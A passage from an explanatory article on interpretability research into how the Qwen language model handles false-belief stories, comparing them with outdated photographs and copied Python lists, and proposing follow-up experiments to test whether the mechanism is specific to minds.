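| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The tasks therefore share part of the signal, but the model does not treat them identically. A code direction has less than a quarter of the usual effect on photographs, which would be unexpected if the model used a single "out of date" switch.

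### How the signal affects the answer

The researchers think the divergence signal guides the attention of later heads. To test this, they measured the average difference in the residual stream between false-belief and true-belief prompts, just before 26 of the heads that fetch the answer. They added four times this difference in prompts where Alice knew about the move and subtracted the same amount in prompts where she did not. The heads' attention moved from one location to the other, as predicted.

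The answers changed much less. The model named the old location in 31% of the true-belief prompts and the current location in 5% of the false-belief prompts. Restoring the 26 heads' original queries undid 58% of the shift in logits on true-belief prompts and 21% on false-belief prompts. Redirected attention therefore explains part of the shift, but other routes must contribute too, especially when the belief is false.

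The signal could also have a simpler explanation: these stories always mention the outdated location first, so the heads could be signalling "use the earlier location". Sahin and colleagues used Python programs to separate the two explanations, since they could add filler before or after the code and move the answer around. The divergence heads' outputs correlated much more strongly with whether the list was a copy or an alias (r = 0.85) than with any of the positions tested (0.21 at most). Patching also still worked when the right answer was at the same position in both programs.

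These controls rule out a signal based on exact position, but not one based on relative order, because the old value comes before the new one even in the matched programs. A story could separate order from divergence by giving the current location first: "The truck is on Juniper Lane now. When Alice last saw it, it was on Elm Avenue." If the signal depends on order, the heads should then favour Juniper Lane when Alice's information is out of date.

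### Two readings of the result

One reading is that the models have no theory of mind. The heads that matter for Alice's belief do much the same thing for a Python list, where no belief is involved, so the model may answer correctly just by tracking values. The divergence signal doesn't specify whose belief it concerns or what that person believes. It is consistent with a switch between an original value and an updated one, which would not count as theory of mind for someone who thinks that requires a system devoted to minds.

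On the other reading, a mechanism can count as theory of mind even if it also handles things like photographs. Alice's belief about the truck is a representation, formed at one time, that may no longer match the world. Any good method of predicting her behaviour has to keep the old location available and recognise when to use it. Text also describes many old photographs, superseded drafts and copied files, which pose the same problem, so training would favour one component that handles them all. If sharing that component meant a network lacked theory of mind, a person whose brain handled beliefs and photographs in the same way would lack it too.

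The brain evidence does not settle whether the mechanism is about minds, because the imaging studies isolate differences between tasks, while the experiments on Qwen emphasise similarities. The imaging studies subtract the response to photographs from the response to beliefs, which removes whatever the two have in common. If the human brain has a general mechanism for outdated information, the subtraction could remove it. The Qwen experiments use a correlation across 1,920 heads, which could miss a few heads with modest effects that matter only for beliefs.

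Sahin and colleagues also cite a 2022 imaging study in which activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflected what another person believed, but not whether the belief was true. Qwen's divergence heads seem to do the reverse, so they may correspond to something other than the region that brain researchers have been arguing about.

The divergence signal is at most part of a mental-state model. Qwen uses it, but the location Alice has in mind and the conclusion that she is out of date both come from elsewhere. A photograph goes out of date whenever its subject changes, but a person does so only if they neither see the change nor are told about it. The model must work out from the story whether Alice saw or was told about the change before it can set the signal correctly. The researchers patched heads only at the last token, so they did not examine how the model does this. Any knowledge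 specific to minds could well enter at that earlier stage.

The result counts against one sceptical explanation, that models pass false-belief tests by remembering the many Sally-Anne stories in their training data. A memorised story about marbles and baskets would not help with `b = a.copy()`. If the model had memorised stories and programs separately, a direction taken from programs should not change its answers about Alice. The model could still have learned a very abstract template, in which something has a value, the value changes, and the correct answer is either the old value or the new one. All the prompts fit that template, and a model could follow it without any general understanding of other people.

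Sahin and colleagues accept that they have neither shown that the models reason about minds nor ruled out circuits specific to belief. They used three story templates, asked only what one character believes about the world, and gave the model two possible answers for each question. They studied two models but steered only Qwen. They also didn't check whether the same heads matter in more varied stories, such as ExploreToM's.

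### Experiments that could separate them

The most direct test would use several characters with different beliefs. Suppose the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and then to Maple Street. Alice leaves before either move, Ben leaves after the first, and Carla sees both. Alice's and Ben's beliefs are both out of date, but Alice should go to Elm Avenue and Ben to Juniper Lane, so a signal that means only "out of date" is not enough to predict where each of them will go.

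A researcher could copy the divergence heads' outputs from a question about Ben into a question about Alice. If the answer stayed "Elm Avenue", the heads would seem to carry only the general signal, and another part of the network would have to track who believes what. If the answer changed to "Juniper Lane", the heads would carry more than that signal. The researcher could then use three photographs taken at the same three moments to test whether the extra information is specific to people.

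Nested beliefs would put two signals in conflict. Suppose Carla knows that the truck is on Maple Street and that Ben left early. To answer "Where does Carla think Ben will look?", the model needs to mark Ben's belief as outdated without also marking Carla's. A photograph of an old photograph would be a partial control, since it has two levels but no minds.

Stories about desires and intentions can test whether the mechanism extends beyond beliefs. If Alice wants the truck to be on Elm Avenue and it is on Juniper Lane, her wish does not match the world, but it is not outdated. Heads that detect any mismatch should respond, while heads that detect outdated information should not. The most persuasive evidence for a mechanism about minds would be a component that the model needs for beliefs, desires and intentions but not for photographs or Python lists. Saxe and Kanwisher looked for a similar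 pattern in the brain when they tested stories about what people want.

False signs would also be a better control than photographs, for the reason Perner and Leekam gave. A wrong sign misrepresents the present, as a false belief does, whereas a photograph or a copied list correctly records the past. A sign that was wrong from the start would distinguish "false" from "old", as would a lie that sent Alice to a street where the truck had never been. A switch between the truck's original and current locations could not produce the right answer in either case.
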